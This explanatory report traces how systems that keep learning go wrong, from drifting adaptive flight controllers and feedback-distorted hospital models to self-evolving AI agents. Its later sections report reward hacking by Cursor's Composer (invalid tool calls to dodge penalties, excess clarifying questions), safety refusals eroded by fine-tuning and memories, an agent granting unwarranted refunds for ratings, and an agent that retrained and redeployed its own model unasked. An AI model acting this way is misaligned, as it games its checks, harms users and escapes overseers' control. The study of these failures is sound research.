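A Lyapunov function, the energy-like quantity introduced in the previous section, proves this. Let K be any fixed number larger than a, and let

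V = y²/2 + (k − K)²/(2g)

From the three equations, the rate of change of V is V' = −(K − a)y², which is never positive. So V never increases, and neither y nor k can grow without limit.

The proof assumes no noise. A real sensor always has some, so the measured y never stays at zero. Its square is positive whether the noise is upward or downward, so the gain keeps rising even when the aircraft is flying perfectly, a problem called parameter drift.

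Suppose that g is 1, k starts at 5, and noise keeps the average of y² at 0.01. (All figures for this one-gain example are invented for illustration.) Then k rises by 0.01 a second. The proof also assumes that corrections take effect immediately. With a equal to 1, a delay of 0.039 seconds that the designers did not model makes the loop unstable once k exceeds 40. k reaches 40 after 3,500 seconds, just under an hour. The error then grows, which makes k rise even faster, and this update rule cannot lower k.

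Quieter sensors only postpone the failure. Halving the size of the noise cuts the average of y² to a quarter, so k takes nearly four hours to reach 40. The drift also slows if the disturbance is a random push on the aircraft itself, because a higher gain reduces the resulting error. If the average of y² started at the same 0.01, k would take a little over five hours to reach 40.

### The Rohrs counterexample

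In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) found that the stability proofs for a wide class of published adaptive controllers all relied on knowing the basic structure of the system under control, including a property that limits how far its output can lag behind its input. Real systems always have some fast behaviour that the model omits, which adds lag that the proofs don't account for.

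Their example looks harmless. The designer believes that the system is first-order, which means that it responds to a step change by settling smoothly at a single rate. In fact it also contains a fast, heavily damped second-order part, whose own motions die out about fifteen times as quickly. In mathematical form the true system is

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

where the first factor is the designer's model and the second is what the model leaves out. The controller has two adjustable gains: k_y multiplies the measured output and k_r multiplies the command. Both start at values that give a stable loop.

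Rohrs and colleagues simulated this controller with different commands and disturbances, and it became unstable in two ways. In the first case, the command contained a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the loop's output lags half a cycle behind. With that lag, corrections reinforce the error. The oscillation grew steadily until the whole loop became unstable. A slower wave, at 8 radians per second, caused no instability in the same test.

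The second way was parameter drift, which occurred with an ordinary command held constant at 2. A disturbance with an amplitude of 0.5 and a frequency of 8 radians per second affected the measured output. The output seemed to settle into a small, steady ripple, but k_y kept changing until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance had the same effect with the command at zero, although it had to be larger to cause instability in a similar time.

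The cause is the same as in the one-gain example. These update rules multiply the error by another measured signal and add up the result over time. If both signals contain a wave of the same frequency, their product usually has a nonzero average, just as y² does, and the running total grows without limit. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that any disturbance, however small, would cause instability through this drift if it lasted long enough. The time needed varies with the inverse square of the part of the disturbance that remains in the output, so halving that part quadruples the time, as halving the noise did above.

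A constant command makes the drift hard to notice. In the example, the steady output matches the command whenever k_r equals 0.5 − k_y. A k_y of −0.65 with a k_r of 1.15 satisfies this, and so does −10 with 10.5. The gains can move a long way along this line with little visible change in the average output, so an engineer who watched only the output would see hardly any warning before k_y passed about −17 and the loop became unstable.

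### The dispute over the counterexample

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence in practical designs. Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues (2011), in *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control*, recall that this conclusion caused an "ideological controversy". They note that Bo Egardt had identified the lack of robustness in 1978, and that Karl Åström later gave a thorough explanation of the simulations.

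Researchers disagree about how much the result depends on the choice of signals. A command that varies enough, at frequencies where the model is accurate, gives the update rule the information to distinguish between pairs of gains. With perfect modelling and no disturbance, such a command makes the gains converge on their correct values. Rohrs and colleagues accepted that sensible limits on the command could prevent the first kind of instability. They had deliberately used a large wave in the command so that the failure would appear within a reasonable simulation time.

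The paper did not accept this answer for disturbances, because designers do not choose them. A pilot also cannot keep weaving about to supply the controller with information. The paper was right about this. In its analysis, filtering the output or error signal did not cure the problem either. However, the result applied to the update rules as published, and the paper left open whether they could be repaired. Later work concentrated on repairing them.

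In the 2011 study, Dobrokhodov and colleagues recreated the 1983 failure with a small unmanned aircraft. Valavani, a co-author, had co-designed one of the algorithms that failed in 1983. The team added an adaptive controller to the aircraft's commercial autopilot and used software to insert extra dynamics. They first ran the real flight hardware against a simulated aircraft. The controller followed slow turning commands well, but drifted into instability when the command reached the frequency at which the output lagged by half a cycle. This was a harsher test than the original example because the inserted dynamics were less damped and much closer to the aircraft's normal range.

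### Bursting

The same run also produced a milder failure. When the command varied at 1 radian per second, the controller worked for a while and then, for about 20 seconds, sent the autopilot turn commands of up to 100 degrees per second. One of the controller's parameters jumped to a new value, and the controller then tracked the command normally again. Engineers call such an episode bursting. Built-in limits on the commands the autopilot passed on protected the aircraft.

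A burst of oscillation can end because the oscillation itself carries information. While the system is quiet, the parameters drift to values that make the loop unstable. The resulting oscillation is large compared with the noise and can push the parameters back to stable values. If the cause of the drift remains, the cycle may repeat. The one-gain rule cannot recover this way because its gain never falls.

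A long quiet period before a burst looks like evidence of safety, although the parameters may have been moving towards instability throughout. A log of the parameters would show this movement, but only someone who knew which values were dangerous would recognise the problem.

### Stopping the drift

Three common remedies each change the update rule. The same example shows their effects, with a = 1, k starting at 5, and the loop unstable when k is above 40.

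With a dead zone, the controller stops adapting when the error is small enough to be noise. The rule becomes k' = gy² when y is more than, say, 0.3 from zero, and k' = 0 otherwise. If the noise never exceeds 0.3, k stops drifting and stays at 5.

The drawback is that the controller no longer learns from small errors, including real ones. A steady error of 0.25 would remain for as long as its cause did. The designer also has to know the size of the noise in advance. If the noise follows the bell-shaped normal distribution, with a typical size of 0.1, it exceeds 0.3 about 0.3% of the time. These rare peaks still raise k by about 1 an hour, so it reaches 40 after about 33 hours, too late for a test lasting one working day to reveal the problem.

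**Leakage**, a remedy also called sigma modification, makes the gain decay unless errors keep it up. The rule becomes k' = gy² − σk, where σ is a small positive number. With σ at 0.001, the gain levels off at 10, where the leak cancels the 0.01 a second that noise adds.

That balance depends on the noise. If the noise doubles in size, the average of y² becomes 0.04 and the gain rises toward 40, the edge of instability. A larger σ would keep the gain lower, but the controller would also lose useful adaptation faster.

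Too little noise is also a problem. If the noise stops, the gain decays from 10 and falls below 1 after about 38 minutes. The error then grows again until it is large enough to push the gain back up, so the decay meant to prevent drift causes a burst. In this example later bursts are smaller, but the error settles at about 0.03 instead of zero.

A variant called e-modification reduces the leak when the error is small, which avoids this forgetting during quiet periods. Dobrokhodov and colleagues tried it in the experiment that had produced bursting and drift. The system stayed stable but followed even slow commands poorly. They reported similar results for ordinary leakage and projection but did not show them. They were promoting their own alternative, L1 adaptive control, which filters the adaptive command, and they acknowledged that more tuning might have improved the older controllers.

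With **projection**, the designer sets a permitted range for each parameter, and the rule discards any part of an update that would take the parameter outside its range. If the range for k is 2 to 30, the gain still drifts upwards, but it stops when it reaches 30 after about 42 minutes.

The gain then stays at the upper limit most of the time, closer to instability than it needs to be. The designer also has to know a range of gains that is safe throughout but wide enough to be useful. If wear increased the delay from 0.039 to 0.052 seconds, a gain of 30 would be unstable. If damage raised a to 35, no permitted gain would be high enough. Narrowing the range protects better against drift but limits how far the controller can adapt to damage.

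Projection is the easiest of the three to defend in a safety case because it limits the gain regardless of the noise. Engineers can analyse the permitted range before release, but they must also show that the loop remains stable while the gain moves within it. The modern controller that Dydek and colleagues simulated for the X-15 combines a leak with a preset bound on the parameters. The leak switches on only when the parameters reach that bound, so it causes no forgetting within the normal range.

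Dobrokhodov and colleagues object that none of these changes lets a designer calculate how the system will behave while it is adapting, or how much model error it can tolerate. Dydek (2007), in *Robustness Margins and High Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, agrees with Jacklin that the usual stability margins do not apply to adaptive control.

NASA tried to preserve those margins when it designed a controller for its Space Launch System rocket. The controller relies mainly on fixed gains, and a simple adaptive part adjusts how strongly it responds. The adaptive part strengthens the response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. The second adjustment is close to the MH-96's rule, but it modifies a controller that engineers designed to be stable without it. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 fighter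 that imitated the rocket's motion, flying more than 100 trajectories, including extreme cases.

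## What goes wrong when a model keeps learning from its own use?

The controllers in the previous section drifted because their update rules treated noise as error. A model that retrains on records of its own use can go wrong even if every record is accurate. For instance, when a hospital model warns doctors about a patient, the warning changes what happens to the patient, and the outcome becomes training data for the next version.

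### Predictions that change their own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In the paper's example, a bank expects a borrower to default and therefore charges more interest, which makes default more likely. A hospital warning usually makes the predicted event less likely, because doctors who act on the warning may prevent the event.

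Ordinary machine learning assumes that data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ), the distribution that results when people use a model with parameters θ. Retraining then follows the rule

θ_new = the parameters with the lowest average error on D(θ_old)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped to produce returns the same model.

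Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of vital signs die if they get no extra care. (All figures here are invented.) Doctors give more care when the predicted risk p is higher, which lowers the death rate to 0.4 − 0.5p. The first model learned from records made before anyone used it, so it predicts 40%. Doctors respond with extra care, and 20% of the patients die.

Retraining on those records produces a model that predicts 20%. Doctors now do less, and 30% of patients die. The next version predicts 30%, the one after that 25%, and the predictions settle at about 26.7%. The resulting model is performatively stable, and its predictions match what happens. But more patients die than under the original model, which kept deaths at 20% while appearing to overstate the risk twofold.

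If doctors respond twice as strongly, so that a predicted risk of p leads to a death rate of 0.4 − p, retraining never settles. The predictions swing between 40% and zero. When the model predicts 40%, every patient survives, and the retrained model treats the warning signs as harmless. It then predicts zero, and 40% of the next patients die.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if a small change in the model causes only a small enough change in the data, and if the error measure is smooth and curves upwards like a bowl. It can fail to converge if any of these conditions is not met. They also showed that under similar conditions a stable model is close to the available model with the lowest prediction error. However, the hospital example shows that accurate predictions can go with worse outcomes.

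Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with models that influence their data strongly. In his simplest case, each new prediction is

f_new = (s + β × f_old) / (1 + δ)

where s is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, β is the strength of the model's influence, and δ is a penalty on large predictions that the developer chooses. Retraining converges when β, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. In the swinging example s is 0.4 and β is −1, so a penalty of 0.5 is enough to stop the swing. The prediction then settles at 16%, and 24% of patients die. The penalty makes retraining stable by understating the risk still further.

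Hardt's more useful result for a hospital is a way to calculate, from three successive versions, how much the model has distorted its own data. In the first example the predictions were 40%, 20% and 30%. A fall of 20 points led to a rise of 10, so β is −0.5, and s is 20% + 0.5 × 40%, which gives the original untreated risk of 40%. The method assumes that doctors respond in the same way throughout. Hardt shows that it no longer isolates β when their response changes between updates, as it probably would in a hospital still getting used to the model.

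Self-fulfilling predictions are harder to notice. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that reserves a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance. Those patients die without the machine, so the retrained model gives the next such patients no chance of survival. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* makes the general point that a model can stay accurate after deployment and still do harm, and that a fall in its ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping.

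### A simulated hospital

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records of 130,000 patients from hospitals in New York and Boston to estimate the damage. The study appeared in a medical journal in October 2023. Its retraining experiment ran as follows:

1. The team divided intensive-care records into ten equal periods and trained a model on one of them to predict death.
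2. They simulated its use in the next period. For a chosen share of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, they changed the record from death to survival.
3. To represent neglect, they also changed 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly called safe from survival to death.
4. They retrained the model on the altered records, tested it, and moved on to the next period.

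They set each model to catch 90% of deaths and counted the false alarms. With only 5% of the predicted deaths prevented, one round of retraining raised false alarms from 56 to 73 per 100 survivors, so specificity (the share of survivors for whom the model raises no alarm) fell from 0.44 to 0.27. AUROC, the probability that the model ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, fell from 0.82 to 0.74. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), the published study found that specificity fell by between 9% and 39% after one retraining.

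The loss at the 5% rate is surprisingly large, and the assumed neglect may explain part of it. If a tenth of patients die, preventing 5% of the predicted deaths alters about 0.45% of all records, and the neglect alters about 0.4%. Preventing ten times as many deaths made specificity fall less than twice as far. Averaged over all rounds, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48 at the 5% rate and to 0.41 at the 50% rate.

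Vaid and colleagues tried adding a field that recorded whether doctors had acted on a prediction and, separately, dropping patients whose doctors had done so from the training data. Both changes helped, but neither fully restored specificity.

A model can also spoil the data for a different model. In another experiment, the team simulated the use of a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death, and then trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, simulated use of the kidney model prevented 18 at the 5% rate and 185 at 50%. The new model's specificity fell by 8% and 14.5%, respectively. This happened without any model being retrained, so freezing a hospital's existing models would not prevent the problem in new ones.

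### What happens in real hospitals

There is little evidence from live use. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review, found only three post-deployment studies that reported how well the algorithm performed in practice. One reported an improvement and two reported marked declines, but a decline can have many causes. *Development and validation of a machine learning model* followed a sepsis model at five hospitals and found it about as accurate as before deployment. The follow-up included 98 patients with sepsis and lasted three weeks, which is too short to reveal a retraining loop.

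The conditions for such a loop exist in Scotland, where family doctors can already see one version of a score that predicts emergency admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* identifies the doctors' possible response to that score as a problem for the version that replaces it. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, examined the question in a live system, CHARTWatch, which has predicted deterioration on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital since October 2020. The concern behind that study came from simulations. Vaid and colleagues' figures are good evidence that the mechanism can do damage, but weak evidence of how much it does in any particular hospital.

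The problem may also lead people to retrain a model that does not need it. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, its measured sensitivity was off by about 40%, and the measured share of its alerts that were correct was off by about 65%. A hospital that trusted those figures might replace a good model with one trained on the distorted records.

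Retraining is much safer when a model's predictions don't affect the outcomes it predicts. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits to one Australian hospital in 2016 and 2017, then tested it on visits from 2018 to 2023. Without retraining, its forecasts were off by an average of 7.4 beds a day. Retraining every quarter cut the error to 4.5 beds and retraining every six months cut it to 4.0, with no clear difference between the two schedules. The simulation had no feedback because no one had used the forecasts. Even if staff had used them, forecasts of total beds would probably change patients' outcomes less than warnings about individual patients.

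Hospitals can also keep some data unaffected by the score by withholding it from a random group of patients. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines this approach. Some patients then go without a warning that might have helped them, and Ansari and colleagues note that withholding the score becomes harder to justify once it is part of standard care.

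### New learning that overwrites old

Retraining can also destroy earlier learning even when the model has no effect on its data. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen in a model with only two weights, whose output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose the model has learned to give 1 for the old input (1, 0), using the weights (1, 0). It now has to learn to give 0 for a new input, (1, 1), for which it currently gives 1.

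Training on the new input alone lowers both weights equally until they reach (0.5, −0.5). The new answer is now right, but the old one has dropped to 0.5 because nothing in the training penalised errors on it. Weights of (1, −1) would get both right, and training on the two cases together reaches them. If the new input had been (0, 1), which does not use the first weight, the old answer would not have changed.

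Transformer reports that forgetting is no less inevitable in large language models than it was in the tiny networks where researchers first saw it more than 35 years ago. It also reports some evidence that larger models forget more. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old data with new. The small added layers mentioned earlier do not work for large changes in skill.

A model can lose its safety training as it keeps learning. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models on ordinary, harmless instructions. Afterwards, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of clearly harmful answers to a set of dangerous requests rose from under 6% to over 30%, and a small Llama 2 model's rose from under 1% to about 16%. The likely reason is that a data set full of helpful answers contains few examples of refusing. That is still true, but both models are now several generations old, so the size of the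 effect may be different today.

How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning that taught the new task equally well. The amount forgotten depended on how far the model's answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. So an update that teaches a model something close to what it already does should cause little forgetting.

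Standard tests may miss the harm done by repeated updates. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes work on intensive-care data in which repeated updates could raise the false alarm rate while AUROC looked stable. This is possible because AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, while false alarms also depend on where the scores fall relative to the alarm threshold. Retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. The review also describes a simulation of the COVID-19 pandemic in which retrained sepsis models outperformed static ones.

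Keeping the old model intact within an update may not preserve what it did for patients. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) studied a model that gained laboratory results, which only some patients had. The hospital could raise alerts for only the top 20% of patients. Of the admitted patients who had no laboratory results and were on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, the system caught 6.3% after ordinary retraining and 0.7% after the update with the new data. The researchers then froze the original model and added a term for the laboratory results. Patients without results kept their order relative to each other, but patients with results moved past them, and the system caught only 7.3% of admitted patients without results. Changing how the system filled the alert list worked better than any change to the model.

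At a new site, by contrast, little of what a model learned earlier may be worth preserving. *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU* tested an intensive-care model at a hospital that had not supplied its training data. Retraining the model there raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.79. The retrained model's performance at the original hospital would matter only if both hospitals used it.

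### Learning from its own guesses

Hospitals eventually find out who died. A camera in a car rarely gets the right answer for each image, so a model that adapts to fog on the road has to learn without labels. Machine learning researchers call this test-time adaptation. A well-known method, Tent, adjusts a small part of the model to make its predictions more confident. For a choice between two answers it reduces the entropy

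H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to one of them. Moving p from 0.7 to 0.9 cuts H from 0.61 to 0.33. The formula does not contain the right answer, so the update strengthens a wrong guess as readily as a right one. The lowest possible entropy belongs to any model that is certain of every answer, including one that gives the same answer to every image.

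Over short runs the method often helps, because most of the model's guesses are right and greater confidence sharpens them. But in 2023 Ori Press and colleagues tested the leading methods on very long streams of images in which blur, noise and other distortions changed gradually. All but one of the methods ended up worse than the same model with no adaptation, including some designed to resist such a collapse. Resetting the model to its original weights at regular intervals did as well as the published methods or better. Resetting is simple, but it also discards whatever the model had correctly learned.

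Generative models face a similar problem when their developers train them on text or images that earlier versions produced. The outcome depends on the share of real data. If 20% of each round's data are real and the rest come from the previous version, then under Hardt's formula, with β at 0.8 and no penalty, an initial error shrinks by a fifth each round, leaving about 11% of it after ten rounds. With no real data, β is 1 and the error never shrinks. Each round also adds new errors because the model learns from a finite sample. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews a proof that such retraining converges as long as the generated share is small enough.

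Labels that arrive later, once the true outcome is known, remove much of the danger. The retrained model in Williams and colleagues' study learned from records of who was actually admitted, so the next update penalised its confident mistakes.

### Rewards and data that people or models can game

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from talking to people on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The company blamed a coordinated attack by some users. Many of the worst posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to, so Tay is a less clear case of corrupted learning than people often assume. It still shows how quickly hostile users can find a way to influence a system's public behaviour. Transformer gives this risk as a reason to be glad that today's chatbots do not update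 their weights after every piece of feedback.

The model can also exploit its reward when no user is hostile. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. The system collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. The new version must pass a set of tests before it goes into service. The cycle takes only about five hours, which keeps the training data close to the current model's own behaviour. Jackson and colleagues think this reduces the danger of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

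Composer found two ways to avoid bad scores. One was to make invalid tool calls, such as a broken request to read a file, on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model wasn't penalised for them. Suppose, for illustration, that success scores +1 and failure −1. A task with a 30% chance of success then scores 0.3 − 0.7, or −0.4, on average, while a discarded example scores zero. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. In the illustration, an invalid call would then score −1, so a real attempt could never do worse.

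The other trick was harder to correct because Cursor wants Composer to ask clarifying questions when a request is ambiguous. Part of the reward came from the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask a question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The reward did not discourage asking too many questions, and the rate of editing fell sharply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

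Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to get away with, because real users complain where a simulated test would just record a higher score. This is only partly convincing, because in both cases the model exploited the rules for turning behaviour into reward, and an unhappy user could not correct the model through an example the system had discarded. Engineers found the problem with the questions by watching the editing rate. Simulation does not prevent reward hacking either. Cursor reports unexpected cases on the artificial tasks used to train a later model, Composer 2.5.

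The company does have evidence that learning from use can improve a model. Compared with users of Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These are the company's own figures, published without margins of error. They also measure much the same user reactions as the reward does, so they would not reveal faults that users don't notice, such as a security hole in code they keep.

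## Do AI agents stay safe as they collect memories, write tools and retrain themselves?

Cursor's engineers decide what feedback Composer learns from, and each new version has to pass tests before customers use it. A self-evolving agent can make many of those decisions itself. After finishing a job, it may write down a lesson, save code or change its own procedure, and then use the result in the next job. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* that such agents are moving from research prototypes to deployed systems. In most of the experiments so far, agents became more willing to do harm as they gained experience, often when the experience was harmless.

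### How an agent updates itself

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe an agent at step t as

A_t = (Θ_t, M_t, T_t, W_t)

where Θ is the model's weights, M the agent's memory, T its tools and saved skills, and W its workflow, meaning the order of its steps and the division of work among several agents. In slightly simplified form, the loop runs as follows:

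1. Act. The agent works on a task and leaves a record of what it did.
2. Receive feedback, such as a test result or a user's rating.
3. Propose. From the record and the feedback, the agent produces a set of candidate updates, Δ.
4. Select. It picks one candidate, δ*, or decides to change nothing. The choice depends on û, an estimate of how useful the update will be, and on c, the evidence that the update is safe and authorised.
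5. Commit. The agent stores the update and becomes A_(t+1) = U(A_t, δ*), where U is the procedure that applies it. That procedure can also revise the update, ignore it or put it in quarantine.

As an invented example, suppose a shop's service agent refunds a customer who was not entitled to it, and the customer gives the agent five stars. The agent might propose two notes for its memory, one recording that this customer received a refund and the other that refunds lead to high ratings. If û forecasts future ratings, the agent will choose the second note. The condition c will block that note only if someone has included a check against the shop's refund policy.

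Both notes are true, and a filter for harmful text would catch neither. Chen and colleagues argue that harmless content like this becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it for longer, with more authority or in more situations than the original facts justify. An observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a standing rule, and finally a reason to use a tool. They therefore separate permission to store an item from "activation authority", the item's right to influence a decision. For example, an agent may be allowed to keep a web page for reference but not to follow instructions written on it.

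Keeping memories according to how useful they are can also remove safeguards. A note warning against deleting a certain folder doesn't raise the agent's score on the many tasks that involve no deletion. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that memory systems tuned only for task performance gradually lose such notes, so later versions of the agent have no record of the constraint. This is plausible, but few researchers have tested attacks that exploit this selection step.

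### Harmless memories, harmful behaviour

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested updates to all four parts of an agent. They call it misevolution when an agent's own updates lead to unintended and harmful behaviour.

Their most striking result came from a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model from Alibaba. The agent spent three rounds working on real software faults and summarised the strategies it had used. The team then asked it for malicious code, with and without those strategies in its input, while keeping the model's weights the same. Without the strategies, it refused 99.4% of the requests and carried out 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and carried out 20.6%, and in the remaining quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded.

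That result came from one agent with one model. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models and allowed only benign tasks into the agents' memories. Some agents gained experience by doing ordinary jobs on simulated websites, others by doing chores in a simulated home. The researchers then gave them harmful requests from three benchmarks, two for the web and one for the home.

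The attack success rate rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark. On BrowserART, which asks agents to do harm through a web browser, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the household benchmark, it rose from 24.5% to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A few of the rises were under two points and might be due to chance, but chance is very unlikely to produce a rise in all 21 combinations.

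Memories make a model's input longer, and length alone can affect its behaviour. To test for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate on BrowserART was 37% without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories must have caused nearly all of the rise.

The team also read the cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of those memories were procedures for getting a job done, or described an action that is fine in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a flame. They showed the agent how to proceed but not when to stop. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memory had mainly helped the agent format its answer correctly, so it completed a harmful task it would previously have failed. These cases count towards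 the attack success rate, although they reflect greater competence more than a loss of caution.

Safety did not recover with further experience. When Zhao and colleagues let the household agents' memory keep growing and tested the agents every 20 steps, the attack success rate rose early and stayed above its starting level for every model. In longer runs of around 800 steps, safety kept declining. Giving the agent more memories at a time also made it less safe, even though each memory was harmless.

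### Learning the wrong lesson

Agents can also learn shortcuts from their memories that earn good feedback but serve people badly. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories for agents in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, then gave each agent a new case in which the approach that had worked before was wrong. One medical agent reassured a patient with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breathing. Seven leading models of the time gave unsafe responses in 71.8% of cases on average when given the histories, and in none without them.

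Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, ran the same kind of test on 11 newer models. The average share of unsafe responses across all models and areas rose from 12.5% without memories to 66.4% with them. Customer service was the worst area, with ten of the 11 models giving unsafe responses in at least nine of its ten cases.

Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 in its reasoning mode gave no unsafe response in any area, which suggests that misleading memories do not always make a model unsafe. But Zhao and colleagues found that the benign experience in their study made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less safe, so it probably does not resist every kind of memory.

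Researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the percentages measure how models respond to a misleading memory, not how often agents form one. Shao and colleagues looked at that separately by simulating 100 rounds of customer service with an older model, Qwen2.5-72B, and asking ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent's safety was stable up to round 50 but had collapsed by round 60. Between those rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

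A single inspection can miss a coming collapse. An assessor who tested the agent at round 50 would have found nothing wrong, and the same is true of one who tests an adaptive controller while its parameters drift unnoticed before a burst. The agent result comes from one simulated run, so it cannot show how common such collapses are.

### Skills, tools and workflows

Agents also save procedures and pieces of code. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied what happens when an agent completes an unsafe task and then writes a reusable skill from the experience. They cleared everything from the session except the skill library, then gave the agent a harmless task in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and skill-writing method produced unsafe skills, and in 15 of them the harm carried over into the new session.

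Saving skills made the agents more useful on benign tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations, but it also increased the harm they did on malicious tasks in 17. A developer who compared methods only by usefulness would miss the increase in harm.

Shao and colleagues tested tools with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacked an ordinary archive, and might write a small tool to do so. It then had to unpack an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across eight models, the second task ended unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the stored tool was insecure, and sometimes the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. In another example, an agent built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer data, then reused it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.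 The agent was using the tool outside the range it suited, as Chen and colleagues describe.

Liu and colleagues repeated the paired tasks with the newer models and found unsafe outcomes in 24% to 56% of cases. They report a rate of zero before self-evolution, but this baseline means little because they count an outcome as unsafe only if the agent reuses a stored tool, which an agent without stored tools cannot do. A fairer baseline would be the same model writing new code for the second task, since that code might be just as insecure.

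Agents often accept malicious code when they turn downloaded software into tools. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects, producing 371 test cases, and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused only 7.28% of them. In Liu and colleagues' later test, 11 models accepted between 82% and 95% of such code. Self-evolution makes the mistake last, because the agent keeps the tool for future jobs, but it is not the source of the weakness, since a fixed model reviewing the same code would presumably miss the problem too.

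An agent can become less safe without any bad memory or tool. Shao and colleagues used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 iterations, judging each version only by its results on ordinary programming problems. The agent began with a single step that wrote an answer, and the best final version made three separate attempts and then chose between them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, while the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

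The final step of the new workflow preferred detailed solutions, so one harmful answer could displace two refusals, even though nothing in the workflow looks dangerous. If each of the three attempts independently refused 36.3% of the time, all three would refuse only 4.8% of the time, which is close to the measured 5.6%. Real attempts at the same request are probably not independent, but choosing the most detailed answer could still explain most of the fall in refusals.

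### Agents that change their own weights

Shao and colleagues examined models that had changed their own weights through self-training. In one method, called Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. In another, an agent that operates a computer generates tasks from its recent failures. Safety fell in all the models trained on problems they had created, although their training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in a run of 200 training steps, unlike the sudden collapse in the refund simulation. After its training, the computer-using agent no longer refused harmful instructions or avoided fraudulent websites. This resembles the catastrophic forgetting of safety training described in the previous section.

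Researchers had set up the self-training in those experiments, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes an agent that retrained a model without being instructed to. Irregular, an AI security laboratory, used the same open model for an application that translated plain English into an invented query language called kelp and for the coding agent that maintained the application. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the model was from Alibaba's Qwen family.

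At first, the application got every test query wrong. Irregular told the agent that users were complaining about wrong answers, asked it to make sure the application handled their queries, and gave it full access to the system's command line. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned that model and deployed the new version. This also replaced the model that would power future copies of the agent.

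Agents were more likely to propose fine-tuning when they had access to the weights and training tools, and less likely when there was a clear way to repair the application itself. More capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or files suggested it, although they were less reliable at completing the whole update.

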